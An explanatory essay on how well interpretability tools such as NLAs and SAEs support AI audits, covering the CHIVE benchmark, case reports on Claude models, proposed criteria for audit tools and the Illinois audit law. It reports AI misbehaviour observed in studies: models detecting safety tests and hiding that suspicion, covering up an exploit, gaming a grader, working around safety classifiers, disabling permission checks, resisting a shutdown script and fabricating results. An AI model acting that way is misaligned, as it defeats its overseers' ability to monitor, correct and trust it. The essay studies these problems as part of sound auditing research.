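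The agent could call one tool up to five times per question. The score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edit that matters gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen edit that doesn't (0.5 is guessing). These are the results for 1,294 questions about Gemma:

| Agent | No tool | Activation oracle | NLA | SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
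| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any agent, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers varied the number of tool calls and the number of activations per call, but Opus's score with tools stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above its score without them. Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help. They also didn't help a smaller model, whether or not it reasoned in writing first, or improve results on a larger set of 4,433 questions that included vaguer and messier cases.

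### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the agents' answers. The NLA changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the edits that mattered and 10% of those that didn't, usually to "no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so the NLA mostly made Opus more likely to answer "no effect", whether or not the edit mattered.

NLA text usually mentioned both the thing the edit changed and the behavior, but it almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behavior, a language model found an explicit statement of the causal link for only 3, or 0.6%. Applying the NLA to every token of the conversation raised this to 1.2%. Weaker hints of the link appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behavior and 30% of those that didn't. But Opus could already get nearly all of this information from the conversation,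 and adding the hints to its predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001.

The NLA text sometimes misled the agent. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting eliminated the behavior. But the NLA text listed famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed the default and leaned towards the right answer.

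Karvonen and colleagues also used the causes and experiments from earlier investigations to train two models to explain their own behavior. Other models read these explanations before predicting the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which made strong predictors worse.

### What the null result covers

Anyone who can run the model can answer these questions by making the edit, for about $2 per investigation. The test is therefore a proxy for questions that no edit can settle cleanly, such as whether a model acted differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the test is a bad sign for the harder questions, which seems right.

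These results may not generalize far, though. The agents could read activations but could not steer the model by changing them, because that would come close to running the experiment. The tools also read only activations, and the link between a cause and a behavior may be visible only in the weights, or may be present in activations in a form these tools miss. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do, since some edits may have effects that are impossible to predict without trying them.

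The NLAs were also for open models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the NLAs' explanations contain many false claims. Improved NLAs might do better, but there is some evidence against this. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA received activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier tokens. These changes and some brief fact-checking improved most of its scores, but not its score on misleading hints, the test closest to CHIVE.

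### What led to the findings on Claude Opus 4.6

Reports from real audits are more encouraging. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA text had described the user as really a Russian speaker long before the reply began. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian started before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the NLA text mentioned the language of the coming reply early and persistently, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

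This made the researchers suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such data, which independently supported the hypothesis they had drawn from the NLA text. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test, because those examples may not have caused the behavior.

In another case, researchers found the problem through ordinary behavioral testing and used the NLA to help explain it. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA text suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer. The text mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer,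 so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original question and outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result. This is good evidence for the early calculation, but it doesn't confirm the conclusion about deception, which an auditor would probably care about most.

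### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

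To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response. They counted a transcript as test-aware if a language model judged that any of the 50 explanations showed awareness of a test. This judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as test-aware on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the tested model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude.ai.

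Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers made three changes that should affect its suspicion and checked whether the measure followed:

- They compared tests with real use, where the measure was generally lower. It flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing tests.
- They steered the model with a direction derived from prompts stating that it was being tested. On all six tests they tried, the measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they subtracted it.
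- They had Claude make the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were within noise.

Each check has a weakness. Tests look different from real conversations, and the judge counted phrases like "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model could recognize a familiar format without thinking it is being watched. Steering adds the direction to the same activations that the NLA reads, so a rise in the measure mainly shows that the NLA can detect the direction. A fall when the direction is subtracted is better evidence. The realistic prompts are probably the fairest check, but their effects were the least clear. I think the checks together are decent evidence that the measure tracks something real.

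The percentages themselves mean much less. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning a test, then:

share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

With 200 tokens per transcript instead of 50, the same chance per token would lead to 70% of transcripts being flagged. Tokens in one transcript aren't independent, so the real numbers would differ, but the choice of 50 clearly matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using it only for comparisons.

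The blackmail test was the only one where the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on that test the NLA measure was lower than the rate of voiced suspicion. One reason is that responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss a short passage. But sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA text didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to where the model voiced suspicion.

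Separate evidence indicates that the suspicion affects behavior. In the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with misuse. Anthropic adds that wondering about a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would also happen in real use. According to the commentary, the inhibition reduced voiced suspicion but had little effect on unspoken suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalyzed transcripts from the same audit and found that both kinds fell on the three tests where suspicion was initially high. Conclusions about unspoken suspicion therefore seem to depend a lot on how researchers measure it.

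### Audits of later Claude models

Developers publish the results of such audits in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a long section on the model's internals, including two cases of covering up wrongdoing. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes how the auditors used gradients to find the SAE features that mattered most for an action, which had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4a*, in the same summary, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from automated behavioral audits.

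NLAs mostly added motives for the model's actions. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra permissions and then removed the evidence. The NLA text described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True". The NLA text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcripts showed what the model did in both cases, but only the NLA text gave these motives.

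These readings are plausible, but the published accounts of the NLA work don't describe an independent check of either motive. The closest is an experiment on a different model, Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it for a random odd number while its system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA text and steered the model with the resulting difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering in a random direction. So a representation of reward can influence what Claude does, at least in this toy setting. The researchers couldn't reproduce the setting through Anthropic's public interface.

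For Opus 4.8, NLAs again surfaced apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates test awareness, and that its evaluators come largely from one model family and may share assumptions. Shared assumptions are a particular concern for NLAs because Anthropic builds them from Claude models and often has Claude judge their output. Suspicion of being tested is hard to measure consistently even when the model voices it. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more voiced suspicion in this model than in other recent ones, while data from the automated auditor Petri suggested the opposite.

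In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it knew they were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) puts the analysis of internals under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", which suggests that the analysis is mainly a check on the behavioral tests. Observing the model's behavior revealed the most concrete problems in the card's summary. Monitoring caught it working around safety classifiers and launching other agents with permission checks disabled, and an outside tester saw it exploit a vulnerability to read files it shouldn't have been able to access.

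### Tracing a behavior to features at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers have used SAEs for a similar kind of debugging. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start with a prompt that sometimes leads to a bad response and sometimes to an acceptable one. For each response, they score every feature by how much it contributed:

score = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

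Here *a* is the activation, *ā* the average activation, *d* the feature's direction, and *g* the gradient, which measures how the loss on that response changes with the activation. Suppose the activation is 3 units above average along the feature's direction, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The score is then 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the response less likely. This approximation avoids running the model separately for each of about two million features. The researchers then subtract the score for the acceptable response and average over many pairs.

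The researchers tried this on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used steering as an independent check. Many of the 100 top-scoring features reduced the bad behavior when the researchers suppressed them, or caused it in a separate, well-behaved model when they amplified them. Fewer features had these effects when the researchers chose the 100 whose activity differed most between the two models.

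The top feature was the same in both cases. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the texts that activate this feature most as "long-form political argumentation", but called what the model wrote under steering "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor who saw only the first description could easily have skipped the most important feature. The method also needs examples of the bad behavior, so it can only help explain problems that are already known.

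### The misses that nobody records

Suppose two companies each publish four cases in which a tool led to the cause of a strange behavior. One used the tool on 5 behaviors and the other on 100. Their reports could look identical, even though the tool worked 80% of the time at one company and 4% at the other. Researchers also have little reason to write up leads that didn't help, or to measure how quickly a colleague without the tool would have found the answer.

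The blackmail test is a rare case where the NLA is known to have missed a model's suspicion, and the researchers could see the miss only because the model had stated that suspicion. On a test where the model said nothing, they would have had no evidence of a suspicion that the NLA missed.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to supply part of the missing comparison. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper to older Claude models without mentioning the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. They repeated this ten times per model and counted how often the reported cause was among the first three:

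| Behavior | Cause reported in the NLA paper | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replying in another language | Training answers left untranslated | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring a tool's wrong result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completing a rhyme | The model planned the rhyming word in advance | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating an answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model memorized a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

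Anthropic's researchers suspected the memorized answer before they used the NLA. The comparison may slightly understate the tool's value, because the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and may have emphasized the relevant details. But the comparison still shows that these causes were fairly easy to guess. If that is typical, an auditor mostly needs help choosing between guesses, and CHIVE found that the tools didn't provide that help.

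### Why both results could be right

The case reports and the null result are compatible if these tools are better at revealing what a model represents than at showing which part of a prompt matters. In the successful cases, the important content wasn't in the prompt. The user hadn't mentioned speaking Russian, the number 491 wasn't in the question, and the blackmail scenario wasn't labeled as a test. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about audit games, where a planted secret stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. In CHIVE, the cause was usually visible in the prompt, like the names "max" and "min", so an explanation that mentioned it gave the agent little new information.

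Another of Bazzani and Mossing's tests fits this account. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. The NLA text sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of explanations for honest transcripts suggested fabrication. However, the results varied a lot between training runs, and content that isn't in the prompt can still mislead, as the list of famous streamers did.

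Anthropic's auditors could also follow up on what they read, by changing "vodka" to "champagne" or searching the training data, whereas the agents in CHIVE had to answer from reading alone. A tool that is usually wrong can still be worth using if each lead is easy to check. When nobody can check a claim about a motive, the CHIVE result is a good reason not to rely on the text alone.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't test the NLAs that Anthropic uses on Claude, so the quality of the NLAs might also explain the difference. Running CHIVE on a Claude model with its own NLA would help separate these explanations.

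## Proposals for what an audit tool must pass

Audit games, case reports and CHIVE give different impressions of the same kinds of tool, so a developer choosing tools for a real audit must decide which evidence counts most. Some researchers want to judge explanations by several virtues together, and others by how much they help with concrete tasks. A third group wants separate evidence for each claim.

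### Several virtues together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the virtues of a good explanation from the philosophy of science, and count a property as a virtue only if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. To qualify, an explanation must describe the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes and make predictions that could fail. Among explanations that qualify, the most important virtues are simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary.

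The argument for judging explanations by several virtues is that an explanation can score very well on one measure and still be bad. For example, NLA text full of false details can have a high FVE, but it would fail a test of whether its claims refer to anything in the network.

Simplicity is the most troublesome virtue because its three measures (parsimony, conciseness and complexity) can rank explanations differently. Suppose a table with 1,000 yes-or-no entries and a set of three unrelated 60-bit rules explain equally well when a model refuses requests. The table is more parsimonious because it counts as one thing, but the rules are more concise, at 180 bits against 1,000. If the table's entries follow a mathematical sequence, a 50-bit program might generate all of them, which would make the table less complex than the rules.

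Each measure of simplicity also has a problem. Under parsimony, a huge table and a single number count as equally simple. Conciseness depends on what the reader already knows. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider how to define simplicity an open problem.

The idea that good explanations are hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score:

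score = log₂(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity in bits

Suppose an auditor's explanation is that a model flatters anyone who mentions their job, and this fits 96 of 100 conversations. The explanation gives each of the other four a probability of 1/64, so each takes 6 bits to encode. An exception covering all four takes 40 bits to state and saves 24, so adding it lowers the score. If 20 conversations had followed the same exception, it would have saved 120 bits, and the auditor should have added it.

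This score is the negative of the length of a two-part code, so like MDL it would rank "always TRUE" above the 23-bit explanation of ARC's circuit. Only the separate requirement for a chain of causes prevents this. The definition covers only small edits, so a completely different explanation might score just as well.

SAEs do fairly poorly on this virtue. Some active features have little effect on the model's output, so a researcher could change their strengths and every prediction about behavior would still hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are more promising, though they are hard to scale.

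The framework's main weakness is that it doesn't resolve conflicts between virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a more accurate explanation may be less simple, and recommend explanations that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Many explanations could meet that standard, so an auditor would still have to choose among them.

### Usefulness or understanding

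*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's team, argues for judging research by proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for goals that nobody can test yet, such as detecting deception in future models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and measured progress by the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity. It improved the scores but couldn't tell what a lower, still imperfect error meant for its goals. It learned far more from trying SAEs on concrete tasks.

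The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represents being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. A steering direction explains very little, so anyone who ranked tools by the quality of their explanations would probably have passed over this one.

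The DeepMind team points out a possible flaw in the example. If the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defends full understanding as the goal. Gao argues that it can let people distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behavior, such as that a model is cooperating or that it is scheming. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

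Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress towards understanding, for example by replacing a network's activations with ones predicted from written explanations and checking whether the network still performs well. All existing techniques score zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. In 2022, explaining one behavior took over two dozen whole attention heads. For behaviors of roughly the same complexity, Gao's team has found circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. However, the team trained new models to have simple circuits, so this isn't yet a way to audit an existing model.

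A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal is attainable. A researcher would have to show that no hidden structure in the model invalidates the answer to even one question before that answer could be considered perfect. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

Others worry that a focus on tasks harms research. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that task scores crowd out understanding when a field tries to pursue both. A commenter on the DeepMind essay says that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by predicting its uses. These are reasonable arguments about which research to fund, but they don't help much with choosing a tool to audit a model that a developer wants to release next month.

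Marks falls between the two camps. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough version, so if interpretability is ever going to be useful, he thinks rough interpretability should be useful already. His argument supports testing tools on tasks now, but it may not hold for tasks that require certainty.

### Evidence for each claim

Another option is to require evidence for each claim an auditor relies on. The flip test and Denamganaï's proposal to test explanations against rival accounts both do this. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, argues that researchers need to check explanations written by models against the models' mechanisms. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that without such checks, false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported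 confidence.

This approach puts the burden of proof on the explanation, as an auditor needs, but checking every claim in it doesn't reveal what it omits. The approach also requires a rival explanation that predicts a different test result, which is hard to find for claims about motives.

Claims that are true of single inputs may also fail to combine into a true account of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a condition for combining them. If one set of a network's parts explains its answer to question A, and another set explains its answer to question B, then the network with both sets switched on should still give approximately the original answers to both. If this holds in general, researchers can merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole kinds of behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure that their own decomposition is robust enough for this.

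### When the score becomes the target

People will start optimizing for whichever criterion is adopted, which will make it less reliable as a measure (Goodhart's law). The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could get an excellent benchmark score and still miss strategic deception.

The damage depends on how people optimize. Suppose 100 tools each have a score equal to their real quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error have the same distribution. Picking the tool with the highest score is sensible, but on average only half of its lead over a typical tool reflects real quality. Training a tool on the score is riskier because the tool can learn to exploit the errors. NLAs trained for reconstruction reached nearly the same FVE whether they started from ordinary guesses or from deliberate falsehoods.

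If a developer trains the audited model until the tool stops raising alarms, the model may have lost the bad behavior, or it may now represent that behavior in a form the tool can't read. Another commenter on Gao's essay argues that any use of interpretability to correct models creates some pressure towards such obfuscation. The pressure is weaker if developers only use the tool to compare approaches and don't train against it directly. The commenter thinks fuller understanding might resist obfuscation better, because developers could fix the cause of a problem, but there is little evidence on this yet.

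The work on Sonnet 4.5 suggests a partial safeguard, which is to avoid optimizing for the result being measured. According to the DeepMind team, Anthropic's researchers could optimize how well a direction suppressed awareness of tests, but optimizing for more misbehavior would have been a mistake because they wanted to measure its rate. Several directions removed all stated suspicion without leading to blackmail, so the researchers had to explore further. If they had kept searching until the model misbehaved, that would also have been a form of selection. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the developer.

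### From planted behavior to real behavior

The DeepMind team recommends audit games but does not fully trust them. It says that searching for a planted goal tests exactly what interpretability is for. It also says that some solutions to the game with reward model biases amounted to an elaborate text search, and that it is highly unclear whether this would work on a real hidden goal. It holds research on deliberately constructed models to a higher standard because those models' quirks may not generalize.

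For misbehavior that arises naturally, the team suggests testing lie detectors on cases where a model faked some tests and a user asks about it. Researchers would first need good reason to believe that the model is being deceptive rather than confused. CHIVE avoids this problem by using only questions that an experiment can answer.

Developers could instead record a tool's readings on every model before release and compare them with problems found later. This would be slow and would leave out problems nobody finds, but it would record the tool's misses as well as its successes. Until someone does this, failures in audit games are probably more informative than successes. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behavior is easier to find than natural behavior. If so, a tool that can't find planted behavior is unlikely to find natural behavior.

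### Four jobs in an audit

People disagree over criteria partly because they treat an audit as a single task. Auditors may need to screen many transcripts, form hypotheses, confirm a particular one, or assure others that a behavior is absent.

**Screening.** Suppose 100 of a million transcripts contain sabotage. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If it wrongly flags only 0.01%, it produces about 100 false alarms, and almost half of its flags are correct. A screening tool should therefore be judged by how much it catches at a false-alarm rate auditors can handle, and by how much it costs to run. Nobody reads an explanation at this stage, so readability and reconstruction hardly matter. A probe will often be the best choice if someone has labeled examples.

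A tool for **suggesting hypotheses** must give auditors at least one good lead among those they have time to check, and that lead should be one they wouldn't have thought of anyway. The DeepMind team considers suggesting hypotheses the main strength of SAEs, though one DeepMind researcher says it is still unclear whether SAEs beat methods that need no access to a model's internals. Marks estimates that discovering unanticipated problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He sees more value in cases where no data can separate two explanations, such as whether a model tells people what it believes or what it thinks they believe.

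False claims are tolerable when the auditor will test every lead. If a tool produces 20 leads, only one of them right, and each takes an hour to check, the auditor finds the problem within 20 hours. The false leads waste time but never reach the final report. This tolerance has a limit, because noisy tools in *AuditBench* distracted the investigator from better questions.

**Confirming a hypothesis.** At this stage there may be no later check to catch a false claim. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model suspects it is being tested. An NLA reports suspicion in 80% of cases where the model has it and 40% of cases where it doesn't. A report of suspicion then raises the probability only to 33%, which is enough to justify further investigation but not to confirm the hypothesis. If the 40% rate were 2% instead, the probability would rise to 91%. A tool used for confirmation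 should therefore be judged by how often it makes this kind of claim when the claim is false, especially when the most plausible rival hypothesis is true.

The confirming evidence can come from a model's behavior as well as its internals. DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. If self-preservation had been the cause, it would probably have kept resisting. The result covers only Gemini, and the research group Palisade found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

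An auditor who wants to show that a behavior is absent relies on a tool finding nothing, so the most important figure is how often the tool misses the behavior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A clean result lowers that chance to about 5% if the tool would find the goal half the time, and to about 1% if it would find it 90% of the time. The only estimates of these detection rates come from behavior that researchers planted, so they may be too optimistic.

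Auditors can't use a tool to clear a model of bad motives if the tool often reports bad motives that aren't there. They could also wrongly clear a model that is sabotaging its work if the tool falsely reports a harmless motive, such as "the model is following the user's instructions".

Ordinary testing gives little assurance about rare behavior. If a behavior never appears in *n* independent, representative tests, an auditor can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that a flaw affects fewer than one task in a million therefore takes about three million clean tests, and even then the auditor learns little about a model that acts differently after release.

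Gao's goal is most attractive for this job, because a complete explanation could cover inputs that nobody has tested. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team, reports that Nanda doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. For now, an auditor of a large model can report which behaviors they looked for and how often their tools find such behaviors when they are present, but can't guarantee that the behaviors are absent.

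### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, requires annual independent audits from January 1, 2028. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

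Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as adding independent verification to a system based on developers' own disclosures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says California and New York have no comparable requirement. However, Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that New York's version required a single audit when a developer became large enough for the law to apply.

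The Illinois audit mainly examines the company. The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and determine whether it has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include publishing and following a safety framework. The audit provision doesn't mention activations, interpretability or any other evidence from inside a model. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't identify any for AI models.

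Evidence from a model's internals could still enter an audit through the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and manages the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. If the developer commits to checking activations for signs of deception, the auditor has to verify that it did so. But no provision requires that commitment, and a developer could comply while relying on a tool that misses most deception. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The law doesn't specify whether those materials include the model's weights, which an auditor would need to run an SAE or an NLA independently.

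The law requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't specify whether NLA text that describes a model as hiding something would justify such a belief. NLA text is often false, so it probably shouldn't be enough on its own, but it would be a good reason to investigate immediately.

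The auditor's report must also describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed. An auditor who used interpretability tools could include each tool's rates of false alarms and misses in that description, although the law doesn't require it.
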